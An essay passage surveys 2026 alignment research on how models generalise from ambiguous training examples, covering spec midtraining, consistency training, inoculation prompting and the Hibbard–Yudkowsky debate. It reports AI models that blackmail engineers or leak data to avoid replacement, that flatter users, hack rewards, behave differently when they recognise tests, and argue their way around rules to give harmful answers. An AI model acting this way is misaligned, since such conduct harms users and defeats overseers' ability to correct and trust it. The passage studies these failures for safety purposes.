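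Researchers can also search a network's internal activity for a pattern that tracks complaints. Finding one doesn't prove that the network judges by complaints, because the network may represent things that don't affect its verdict. To test this, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the verdict changes too, as Nadaf did when he blocked the activity associated with reckless speakers. Such findings may not carry over to other models, as Li and colleagues found with their misaligned models.

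Different parts of a system can also learn different things, as the critic and the agent did in CoinRun. Someone who inspected only the critic would probably have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Asking the model itself

Developers can ask a language model whether it judges actions by harm or by complaints, but they need some reason to believe the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can make a model report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

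One example is a program that predicts whether computer code is correct. An engineer rewards the answers that match the engineer's own judgment. An honest program gives the answer it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the engineer would consider most probable.

Suppose the engineer checks 1,000 pieces of code and overlooks the bug in 20 of them. An honest program that spots every bug earns 980 rewards, while a perfect evaluation simulator earns all 1,000. The first of the paper's two theorems on this problem extends this result to any evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the program can learn to predict. With such an evaluator, every "robustly capable" program (one that earns as much reward as possible in any situation) is an evaluation simulator.

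If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, both programs earn 1,000 rewards, so "report what is true" and "report what the engineer would believe" fit the training equally well, just as the harm rule and the complaint rule fitted the eight labels. According to the second theorem, the training method may then produce the evaluation simulator if it does not favor one equally capable program over another and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training examples.

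Several of the paper's assumptions make honesty easier than it would be in practice. The program and its developers describe the world with the same variables, every question clearly refers to one of them, and the program is never mistaken about what it observes directly. But as in real training, the feedback can depend only on what the developers can observe.

The most important assumption is indifference, which means that a method may produce any program that fits. It follows almost immediately that the method may produce a bad one. Real training has inductive biases, which could favour honesty or work against it. The second theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on rewards alone, but it doesn't show that dishonest programs are likely. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that examine the model's internals as an additional source of feedback, which could distinguish honest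 programs from dishonest ones that fit equally well.

The theorems concern questions about the world, such as whether code works. Questions about a model's own principles are probably harder, because developers usually have no correct answers to train on. A model that had learned to give answers its developers liked would answer "harm" whichever rule it followed. A model might also lack accurate beliefs about how it reaches its verdicts.

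Taylor and colleagues discuss a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to train a system to produce a report with each action. A system that writes a novel, for instance, would list the works it drew on. Training would reward informative reports, even those that revealed plagiarism. This could help, because copying a book is easier than detecting the copying. But someone has to decide what the report should cover, and a list of books wouldn't reveal an offence the developers hadn't thought of.

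### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

When people can't check whether a model's answers are correct, they can still check whether the answers are consistent. Consistency training, which needs few human labels, rewards a model for responding similarly when a question is reworded, reformatted or asked again. But a program that follows the complaint rule gives the same verdict on every rewording of a story that keeps the complaint.

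In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. To produce one fault, they trained models on questions about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each example, a user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it, so the examples fitted both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". They then tested the models with users who proposed wrong answers and counted how often the models agreed.

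Consistency training usually made this fault worse, and only 25 per cent of 174 runs reduced it. One method trains a model to have the same internal activity whether or not a question contains a misleading cue, such as the user's wrong answer. This method raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

The same method greatly reduced two other faults. Emergent misalignment fell by 17.2 points, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, fell by 55.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that a fault survives if it is stable. The flattering answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many different forms. The method had no overall effect on a coincidence they planted in restaurant reviews, where mentions of "ambiance" went along with certain ratings. About half of the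 173 runs showed an improvement.

The flattery result depended on how the models had already been trained. In two Llama models that had only been pretrained, consistency training increased agreement with wrong answers by an average of 19.8 points, but it made almost no difference in the versions already fine-tuned as assistants. Earlier studies had used similar methods to reduce flattery. Their models usually answered well when a question contained no misleading cue, so consistency training spread those good answers to questions that did contain one. Africa and Mani's models often gave flattering answers even to ordinary questions.

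Consistency training also had the side effect of making the models comply more with harmful requests on a separate test. Their average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Developers who tested for safety only before this training would have missed the change.

### When models recognise the tests

If a model can recognise tests, one that has learned "behave well" will act the same in every test it recognises as one that has learned "behave well when someone is testing you". Only a test that the model mistakes for real use can distinguish the two principles. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

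To make tests more realistic, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. Mistakes in these simulations can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In one OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the evaluation itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. A model might ignore a warning, for example, if it thinks the test measures whether it can finish the task. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better on them also tended to do better in real use.

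Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how the company trained the current models, and on its tests of them. Together, these can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them, provided they don't all miss the same problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A coincidental pattern can easily cause the second problem, because it may affect behaviour only in cases where the pattern and the intended principle call for different behaviour.

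In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

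Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the models' misalignment did indeed pose a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk could rise as models become more capable, even if their values stay the same.

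## Does it help to teach the reasons along with the examples?

Tests and audits happen after a model has learned its principle. Developers can also try to keep it from learning the wrong one by giving it the reasons behind its examples. When an annotator preferred the longer answer to the nonsense question about a flurk, only the written explanation showed that the reason was tone. A model trained on such explanations might learn the intended principle even when its examples fit several principles.

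### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using examples that fit two principles equally well. Some developers set out how their models should behave, and often why, in a document called a model spec or constitution. Li and colleagues add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict a large and varied collection of machine-written documents about its spec, as it would any other text. The model trains on demonstrations only afterwards.

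The researchers wrote two specs that favoured the same cheeses, for instance cream cheese over Brie. One spec justified these preferences by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. They gave documents about a different spec to each of two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that had only been pretrained. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed these preferences. The conversations fit either value, and they also fit an assistant that simply likes cream cheese.

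Each copy generalised to the value described in its documents. The first preferred affordable things in areas the conversations didn't cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

As with the outdated bird names, the examples fit both explanations equally well, so which one is more probable depends on the prior, and here the documents had changed the prior. The conversations can still make both values more probable by ruling out the possibility that the assistant has no particular preferences.

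In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the experiment on six models and got less consistent results. The documents often changed a model's values even without the cheese conversations, so the team measured whether the two kinds of training had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model favours affordable things 30 per cent of the time with neither, 45 per cent with the documents alone and 35 per cent with the conversations alone. Adding the separate increases of 15 and 5 points to the original 30 gives 50 per cent. Only a higher figure with both would suggest that the documents had changed what the model learned from the conversations.

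Six of the twelve tests showed a clear extra effect, one showed a marginal effect, and five showed none. The Llama model showed an extra 16 points for America and none for affordability. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the data. Still, the evidence that documents can shift a model's values is better than the evidence that they change how it interprets ambiguous examples.

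### Agents that learn they will be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested the method on more serious behaviour. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent and finds out from the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The test was out of distribution, since the demonstrations were short conversations with a single question and answer.

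The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with little information about its situation shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers compared their method with deliberative alignment, in which developers train a model to reason about its rules before it answers. Deliberative alignment also includes reinforcement learning, but the researchers copied only its fine-tuning stage.

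This table gives the share of tests in which the models acted harmfully. It includes the results Baines and colleagues got when they retested the published models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning (deliberative alignment) | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
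| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Training on the documents alone or the demonstrations alone fell far short of training on both. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the demonstrations, models trained on both the documents and the demonstrations still did better than models trained only on demonstrations with reasoning.

The advantage depends on how many demonstrations there are. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or word fragments). A Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to do as well as one that wasn't. For Qwen3, it was about a tenth as many when the demonstrations included reasoning, and with enough of them, training with or without the documents brought harmful behaviour close to zero. At that point the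 test could no longer distinguish the two methods, so it can't show whether the documents would still have helped in harder situations.

### Reasons, or just more detail?

A spec that explains its rules is longer than one that only lists them, so any benefit might come from the extra text. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, which was as long as the second, split the rules into many narrower ones.

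The detailed rules and the explained rules both reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. They differed more in how often the models twisted a rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the detailed rules and 2 per cent with the explained rules. On Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. Reasons therefore seem to help a model interpret its rules, but the experiment also gives some support to detailed rules, which did better than bare rules on both measures.

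Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found almost no benefit from teaching reasons. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that shared five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. The first constitution gave no reasons. The second gave as the reason for following the rules that the model's constitution assigned them. The third based the rules on American interests, with the model avoiding harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. When asked why they had made a choice, the models trained on the second and third constitutions gave the reasons they had been taught.

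The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests written as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b went from 8 to 82 per cent harmful answers on these requests in 60 training steps. The models with constitutions had reached 60 per cent by then and had roughly caught up after 120 steps, so their reasons made little difference to the outcome. A model trained without the rule against harm took about as long to change, so the delay didn't come from that rule.

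These models had retained their rules. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. One such argument was that a shiv is "just a small weapon".

The result is evidence against the idea that any reason is good enough, but it is weaker evidence against giving good reasons. America's reputation is a poor guide to whether a shiv is dangerous, whereas concern for the person who might be stabbed would answer the question. Khursheed and colleagues also ran the training only once for each constitution and then directly rewarded the model for breaking it, while Li and colleagues tested their models without any such reward.

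### How Anthropic changed Claude's training

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this. Its researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar situations, in which the assistant could have got its way unethically but didn't. The model's rate of misconduct, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

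They then had the model produce new answers to such situations with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only answers in which the assistant behaved well. These answers contained more ethical reasoning. In one, the assistant noted that changing some performance data would amount to falsifying records. An ordinary answer might have ignored the temptation and just done the task. Training on the new answers reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent. Since the assistant resisted temptation in both sets of answers, the difference probably came from the reasoning.

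Further examples of this kind, about 85 million tokens in all, lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a set 28 times smaller, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant only gave advice. For example, a user might want to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly lower than before any of this training. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the rewriting could have improved the recommendations as well as the explanations.

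Examples that closely resembled the test improved the test result but did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on the much smaller set of advice did best. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. It was trained on situations like the test and almost stopped blackmailing, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. When all the examples come from the same kind of scene, they fit both "behave well" and "behave well in scenes like this one".

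The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved admirably. Training on one large collection of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the test situations. In separate experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

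These are a company's results on its own models, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The experimental models had at least finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it wasn't in their pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution applies the same idea to all of Claude's behaviour. The company argues that its models need to understand why it wants them to act in certain ways so that they can apply broad principles in situations nobody foresaw. Where the constitution sets rules, Anthropic tries to explain them, hoping that Claude will understand and ideally agree.

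Anthropic keeps some absolute prohibitions for especially serious cases. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and easier to check than judgment, and considers them most useful where mistakes would be very harmful or where flexibility would invite manipulation. The experiments are stronger evidence for giving reasons than for replacing rules with judgment, since detailed rules also helped in Li and colleagues' comparison.

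### Explaining away a bad example

Reasons can also limit what a model learns from examples of bad behaviour. Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues), describe training a model on such examples with an added instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers picks up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

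The instruction explains the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general, as in the security class example where users asked for flawed code. The model does learn to write in capitals, because nothing explains them.

Tan and colleagues then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training a model on insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it almost never became broadly misaligned. The same instruction also reduced the misalignment caused by training on examples of cheating on tasks, and even on harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A similar-looking instruction that only mentioned writing code had no such effect.

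An instruction's meaning matters even when the model has only just learned that meaning. The researchers taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect on writing in capitals, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

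Wichers and colleagues applied the method to a coincidental pattern in restaurant reviews. In their training examples, every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. They reversed the pattern in the test, so a model that relied on the ambiance would do badly. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings restored most of the accuracy lost because of the coincidence.

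They also trained a model on programs that passed the one test shown in the question and failed on other inputs. When the training included an instruction to write code that worked only for that test, the model wrote correct programs more often than before, although none of the training examples were correct. It had presumably learned useful things about coding without learning to cheat in general.

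Developers have to know which unwanted lesson to expect before they can write the instruction, though they can sometimes be vague. Tan and colleagues protected a model against a hidden trigger for bad behaviour by mentioning only "an unusual token", without identifying the trigger or the examples that contained it. But they still had to suspect that there was one. The instruction also can't teach the intended principle. If developers told a model to judge thefts by whether the owner complains, it might not adopt that rule, but it would fall back on whatever it already understood about theft, which would help only if that understanding was better than the complaint rule.

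Small changes in wording can also matter. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They recommend testing instructions on the model before training it, because those that produce more of the bad behaviour at that stage usually prevent more of it afterwards. Two of the six models they checked became more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

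A more serious problem is that the bad behaviour may only be hidden. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained in this way could pass the usual tests and then misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. GPT-4.1 trained on the security class examples also became misaligned when a question contained cues from them, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

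The training instruction had itself become something like a coincidental pattern, because the models had learned to misbehave in its presence but recognised it partly by its form. Training on answers the models had written themselves, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that bad behaviour spread beyond the contexts to which an invented word was meant to confine it. Prompts that negated the training instruction often still produced the behaviour.

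### Reciting reasons without acting on them

A model can learn to repeat a reason without being guided by it. Baines and colleagues tested for this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. A charter requires the AI to choose the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties, while a rival principle favours the cheapest crew. They had one model read documents about the charter and another read documents about maximising profit, then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the two principles favoured the same crew.

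When the principles later disagreed, the first model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent. That supports Li and colleagues' claim that documents can determine which principle a model learns from ambiguous examples. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the opposite principle, the first model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

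Bayes' rule helps to explain why so few examples mattered. Suppose the documents make the charter 10,000 times as probable as the profit rule. The thousands of ambiguous examples don't change those odds. If an example that breaks the charter to save money is 50 times as likely under the profit rule, three such examples multiply the odds in that rule's favour by 125,000, which makes it 12.5 times as probable as the charter. Real training is slower and less tidy, but documents that decide between the rules when the examples fit both equally well have little influence once the examples clearly favour one.

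The examples did favour profit, so the first model had arguably learned the right lesson from them. In practice, though, labels can share errors, such as rating flattering answers too highly, that all favour the same competing principle.

Baines and colleagues found a less drastic effect when they repeated the experiment with the email agent. When they replaced 2 per cent of the good demonstrations with bad ones, harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent. Without the documents, it was 65 per cent, so the documents still gave considerable protection. At 20 per cent bad demonstrations, the model was as harmful as it had been before any of this training. Qwen3 reached that point only at 80 per cent. Li and colleagues had reported more robustness, but according to Baines and colleagues, their test started with a model that was already harmful about half the time and so had little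 room to get worse.

Documents might also teach a model to behave well in ways that nobody has demonstrated. In one experiment, the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in one large model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without working through any cases. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, compliance with rules that appeared only in the documents fell during fine-tuning.

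However, these rules are largely arbitrary. Nobody could infer from the purpose of a programming language that its lines should end in two semicolons. A moral reason is supposed to let a model work out the right behaviour in a new case, but the experiments mostly tested whether models would apply rules they had read.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested broader behaviour and also found little benefit. Researchers trained one model on about 230,000 fictional scenarios and articles in which AIs chose to behave well, and another on a similar number in which AIs chose to behave badly. Both models were then trained in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to its training documents. In realistic conversations, the two usually behaved about equally well, and on tasks where they acted as agents,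 neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents. The documents included the fictional AIs' reasons but didn't explain the model's own spec, and OpenAI left out the training on good conduct that normally follows.

Documents may also fail when they contradict what a model has already learned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then rewarded them for doing it. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking, as intended, but learning to do it still made them broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting, which attaches the explanation to the training examples, prevented this in the same experiment. Jose and Stastny found that documents influence later training more predictably when they teach a new association than when they have to override an old one.

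Kutasov and colleagues found more encouraging evidence on whether models act on what they read. Among their experimental models, those that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Reasons are also text, and a model has to generalise from them as it does from examples. The reason "wrong because it hurts the victim" rules out the complaint rule, even if every theft in the training examples drew a complaint. But it leaves open whether a victim who never finds out has been hurt. Developers can add an explanation of "hurt", but that explanation can also be interpreted in different ways, as Kripke's sceptic showed with "count". How much a model can learn from a reason therefore depends on what it already takes the words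 to mean.

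## Does the worry survive now that language models understand human morality?

Language models now understand most moral words much as people do. Bill Hibbard, the computer scientist whose plan Yudkowsky criticised in *Magical Categories*, argued in 2006 that any sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share people's categories. He thought this largely answered the worry about machines with the wrong values.

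### Would a superintelligence mistake a smiley face for a person?

In 2001, Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness, then building more intelligent machines to value that happiness. In 2003, Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would value "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" just as much. The plan would seem to work until the machine could make them. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, he replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy.

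Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because the machine would be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face, which even simple neural networks can learn to do. In an earlier reply to Yudkowsky, he had asked whether the plan was supposed to fail because the machine lacked intelligence or because it lacked friendliness. He considered the tank network's mistake a failure of intelligence, and therefore not evidence about a superintelligence.

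Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way people want. Any program can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in a photograph determines which category people want it in. If the army had wanted a weather detector, and a slightly different program had learned to detect tanks from the same pictures, the researchers would have thought that program stupid. Even a far larger network would have made the same mistake, because its size wouldn't supply the missing information.

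Yudkowsky also thought the correction would come too late. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, he argued, a vast number of tiny smiles would far outweigh the frowns of a few programmers.

Hibbard made his best argument in his last reply to Yudkowsky that June. He said that people depend on agreeing about categories, and nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being, so a machine rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn to agree with them. By then, Hibbard had given up the idea that how the machine recognizes happiness should be set in advance, and wanted the machine to keep learning as the world changed.

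Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine would then need the right idea of agreement. Otherwise it might count tiny speakers chirping "Good job!" as people who agreed with it. In *Magical Categories*, he added that even a machine with exactly the right idea of a human smile could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this second objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he wrote that his machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy. Soares says that Hibbard has also acknowledged the flaw about easily made imitations of happy people, but in that note Hibbard still rejects the smiley-face objection and calls it moot. The error he does admit would affect even a machine that recognised satisfaction perfectly.

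### Barnett's argument

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard pointed out that linguists had spent generations writing rules for language, but programs did better when they learned from large amounts of real text. He expected the same to be true of human values, and this prediction has held up well. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation".

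By 2023, language models could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. His argument depends on separating three achievements:

- A machine understands human values if it has an accurate model of them somewhere inside. It might still lie about them or say nothing.
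- People have specified human values if they have something they can consult that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones.
- A machine cares about human values if it acts to promote them.

Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone. But he thinks MIRI's researchers also expected human values to be hard to specify, and that GPT-4 came close to specifying them as well as an average person would. His evidence includes a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett expected that near-future AI systems would not fail so badly at such a task.

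If Barnett is right, coincidental patterns lose the advantage of being simpler to describe than human values. Suppose a learner halves a rule's starting probability for every extra bit (a single yes-or-no choice) needed to describe it. Describing from scratch what people value might take a million bits, while describing "things that look like smiles" might take a thousand. The learner would then need an enormous amount of evidence to prefer the intended rule. But a model that has already learned both ideas from text only has to pick one out. If that takes 20 bits for either idea, the two start out equally probable.

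But such a model also has a concept of what the people rating its answers will approve of, and picking that out might take 20 bits too. This rival is much closer to the intended principle than smiles are. Like the evaluation simulator, it fits the ratings better than the intended principle does if the raters make predictable mistakes. One commenter on Barnett's post argued more generally that the relevant measure is a goal's simplicity given everything the model has already learned. Understanding morality therefore gives the intended principle a large advantage over crude rivals, but not over rivals that the model has learned equally well.

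Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people will approve of. He thought the complexity of human wishes mattered because it is harder to get a complicated goal into a machine's preferences than a simple one.

A commenter suggested Barnett meant that the instruction could now be short, because a few lines of code could tell a machine to ask GPT what is good. A critic replied that a few lines could also tell it to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up, and that nobody regards this as progress. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes it.

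### Knowing and caring

Soares compares a machine that understands its designers to people who understand evolution. Sexual desire spread through natural selection because it led to children, so reproduction is, loosely speaking, its purpose. People who learn this go on having the same desires and don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. A machine could likewise know exactly what its designers meant and have no reason to do it.

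The comparison with evolution shows that people can understand a goal without being motivated by it, but it differs from the training of a language model in two ways. People acquired their desires long before anyone knew about natural selection, so evolution could not have used the idea of reproductive success to shape those desires. A language model usually learns moral ideas in pretraining, before its developers train it to behave in particular ways. Developers can also keep training a model when it does something they didn't intend, whereas natural selection has had little time to respond to contraception.

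Stephen McAleese, another commenter on Barnett's post, gave an example of how training could connect the two. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so the reward model starts with whatever the language model learned about human preferences. It then only has to learn to use that knowledge when scoring answers.

Some commenters asked what it would mean for a language model to merely predict human preferences without having any. The question is easier to answer if "caring" refers to behaviour. Developers could ask a model whether an action is wrong, then put it in a situation where it could take that action. If understanding morality makes caring about it easy, a little training should get the model to act on its judgments, even in unfamiliar situations. If understanding and caring are largely separate, the model should sometimes do things it would call wrong,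 especially where training rewarded something else.

Anthropic's experiments with Claude support the first prediction, since training the model to give good advice about users' dilemmas also improved its own conduct.

Other results fit the second prediction better. Baines and colleagues' model kept endorsing its charter after it had largely stopped following the charter's rules, and some of the models trained to choose option A still chose it after working out the right answer. Reward models favoured vague and flattering answers despite what they had learned in pretraining.

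Training can therefore connect a model's moral knowledge to its conduct, but the connection doesn't form automatically, and a small amount of contrary training can weaken it. This fits the view of Vojta Kovarik, who commented that current language models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubts that powerful systems would care robustly. To care robustly, a system would have to care about nothing else that conflicts with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep doing so when it pursues its goals much more effectively. He would be more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules.

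### Learning values as well as faces

If a machine does come to care about roughly the right things, it is still unclear how much the remaining errors would matter. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of objections to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, Grace (2022) suspects that the errors would be small. She compares such a machine to programs that generate pictures of human faces. Nobody could write down exactly what makes a face look human, but these programs learned it from examples, and their faces almost never lack a nose.

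Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component could ruin the future. For example, a machine whose values left out boredom might repeat the same perfect moment forever. Grace answers that people make this kind of mistake when they write values down from memory, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples is more likely to get every component slightly wrong.

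A small calculation shows how different these two mistakes are. Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and variety, and the real value of the result is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. The best division is 50 units each, which gives a value of 50. A machine that gives variety the wrong weight will spend too little on it:

| Weight the machine gives variety | Units spent on variety | Real value | Share of the best possible |
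|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 50 | 50.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 40 | 49.0 | 98% |
| 10% | 10 | 30.0 | 60% |
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 20% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.0 | 0% |

A moderate error does almost no harm, so Grace is right that it is much less worrying than leaving variety out altogether, which would lose everything of value.

She also expects the gap between human and machine values to shrink with more data. This is true when the gap comes from coincidences in a small sample, but not when it comes from features that go together throughout the present world, such as looking happy and being a real person. Language models have an advantage with such features over a program trained only on photographs, because their training data includes many stories about lifelike robots.

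Generating a typical face is also easier than finding the best one. A face generator produces pictures like those it has seen. A machine that pursues a goal may instead search for whatever scores highest, and pictures made to maximise a face recogniser's score can look nothing like a face. Suppose a language model judges most plans well, but overrates one in 10,000 so badly that it scores them above every good plan. It would seem almost perfect in an ordinary test. But a machine that used it to pick the best of a million plans would find about 100 overrated plans at the top of the list.

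### What happens to a variable the goal leaves out

Soares uses a result from linear programming to explain why a search for the highest score can be so destructive. Linear programming is the mathematics of getting the most out of limited resources when the effects of each choice simply add up. In such problems, there is always a best solution at a corner of the range of possibilities, where some quantities are as large or as small as they can be. If the goal leaves out something people care about, the machine will push that thing to an extreme whenever doing so frees resources for something the goal includes, as Russell warned.

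Suppose a machine has 1,000 units of resources. Making one person happy takes 10 units, and making a lifeless imitation of a happy person takes 0.1. During training, nobody knows how to make imitations, so the machine makes 100 people happy whether it counts happy people or happy-looking things. Once imitations become possible, a machine that counts happy-looking things makes 10,000 imitations and leaves no resources for people.

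Now suppose the machine has nearly the right values and treats an imitation as worth only a small fraction of a happy person. It can use all its resources to make either 100 happy people or 10,000 imitations. If it values each imitation at 0.9 per cent of a person, the imitations are worth as much as 90 people, so it makes people and the error does no harm. If it values each one at 1.1 per cent, they are worth as much as 110 people, so it makes only imitations.

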